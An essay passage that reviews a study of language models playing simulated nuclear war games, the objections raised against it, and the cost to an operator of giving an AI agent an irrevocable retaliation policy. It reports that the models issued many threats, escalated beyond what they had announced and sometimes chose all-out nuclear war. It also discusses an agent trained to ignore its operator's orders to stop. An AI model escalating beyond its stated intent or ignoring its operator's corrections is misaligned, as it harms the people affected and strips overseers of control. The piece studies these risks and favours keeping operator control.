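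The models often talked about retaliation. Payne counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", of which GPT-5.2 made 241. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of these threats, compared with 25 per cent of all actions at the nuclear level, so it is unclear whether the threats had any effect. In one game, GPT-5.2 warned that it would respond to nuclear use with "appropriate measures". Claude had already used a nuclear weapon by then, and GPT-5.2 was still only hinting that it might use one.

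The models chose separately on each turn whether to retaliate. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its more serious moves. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time. Using nuclear weapons rarely made an opponent back down. Payne's appendix counts 4 of 28 cases, or 14 per cent, though the main text gives 18 per cent. In the other cases the opponent held its position or escalated. This sometimes amounted to retaliation, but the opponent could have done something else.

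No player in these games could set up retaliation that it would be unable to call off. The closest thing was an accident rule, under which the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing a model's nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war this way, after choosing a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war. The accidents are examples of an agent losing control of its own escalation, but the models had not committed themselves to anything.

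The experiment therefore provides good evidence that these models make threats easily and that other models often ignore them, but little evidence about binding threats. To test those, a researcher could let each model submit a retaliation rule at the start, show the rule to the opponent and have the game carry it out.

### Objections to the war games

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) notes the alarming headlines that such experiments have produced. One reason for caution about the results is that the prompts encouraged aggression. In one scenario, Payne told the models that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Another prompt described one leader's style as "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini, playing that leader, wrote of projecting "an image of unpredictable bravado". The rules also gave territory to whichever side escalated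 further.

Payne replies that some historical framing is desirable because it lets models draw on what they know about strategy. Each model also played both countries, and the three behaved very differently with the same prompts, which shows that the prompts did not determine everything. But all three may have responded to the same encouragement in different ways, so the results do not establish how often the models would have used nuclear weapons with calmer prompts.

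The stakes were also imaginary, and a model that recognises that it is in a game has no reason to act as if millions of lives depended on it. Payne accepts that the scenarios are artificial and told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". The argument for studying the models anyway is that they already advise human strategists, which is a fair reason to care how they reason about escalation. But giving advice is very different from running a retaliation policy automatically.

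Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. In the most striking result, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a split this lopsided about 3 per cent of the time. The result is suggestive, but the games with deadlines also had different stories and opponents, and Payne concedes that the design cannot fully separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the deadline.

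The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne's totals mix accidents with choices. There were 46 accidents, and all of them made a model's action more extreme. Payne explains that accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, but still counts them as the model's behaviour in the tables and wrongly says in some footnotes that the model chose them. The objection is right. It hardly affects the finding that models would threaten nuclear war, but it makes the figures for the most extreme actions a poor guide to what the models chose to do.

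### What an irrevocable policy costs the operator

If an operator keeps the power to stop its agent, opponents can sue, bribe or threaten the operator, or just count on it to call off retaliation that no longer serves any purpose. But an operator who gives up that power can no longer correct the agent's mistakes. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, describes oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. These measures do little good if the operator has no way to fix the faults it finds.

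Faults can appear after a policy has passed every test. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each month that some change makes the manufacturer's trigger faulty, for example because the supplier starts storing files with a company that also serves the rival. The faulty trigger has a 10 per cent chance of misfiring each month until somebody repairs it. If the manufacturer finds and repairs faults at the end of every month, the chance of a misfire over a year is about 1 per cent. If it locks the policy for the year, the chance is about 5 per cent.

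Others may also trigger the policy deliberately. A rival that wanted the supplier's parts for itself could plant the designs on its own server and let the manufacturer's program cancel the orders. The manufacturer might discover the trick within an hour and still be unable to stop the cancellations.

When the punishment is severe, an operator can often keep a way to stop it and still deter an attack. If an attacker in the attack game thinks the operator is 80 per cent likely to call off the retaliation, the remaining 20 per cent chance still makes an attack worth −12 points. A milder punishment has to be more likely to have the same effect. If leaking the designs earns the supplier $10,000 and retaliation would cost it $15,000, the chance of retaliation has to be above two in three to deter the leak, so a 20 per cent chance would not be enough.

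Giving up control therefore makes most sense where a mistake would do the least damage. The manufacturer could lock a modest deposit in a smart contract that expires after a month, but still decide for itself whether to cancel its orders. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* predicts a market for commitment devices because they help people reach agreements, and small, temporary ones would work for many ordinary deals.

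Training a model to ignore its operator would be a much worse way to make its threats believable. A developer would have to teach the model to carry out a threat even after its operator told it to stop, and the model might then ignore the operator's other corrections too.
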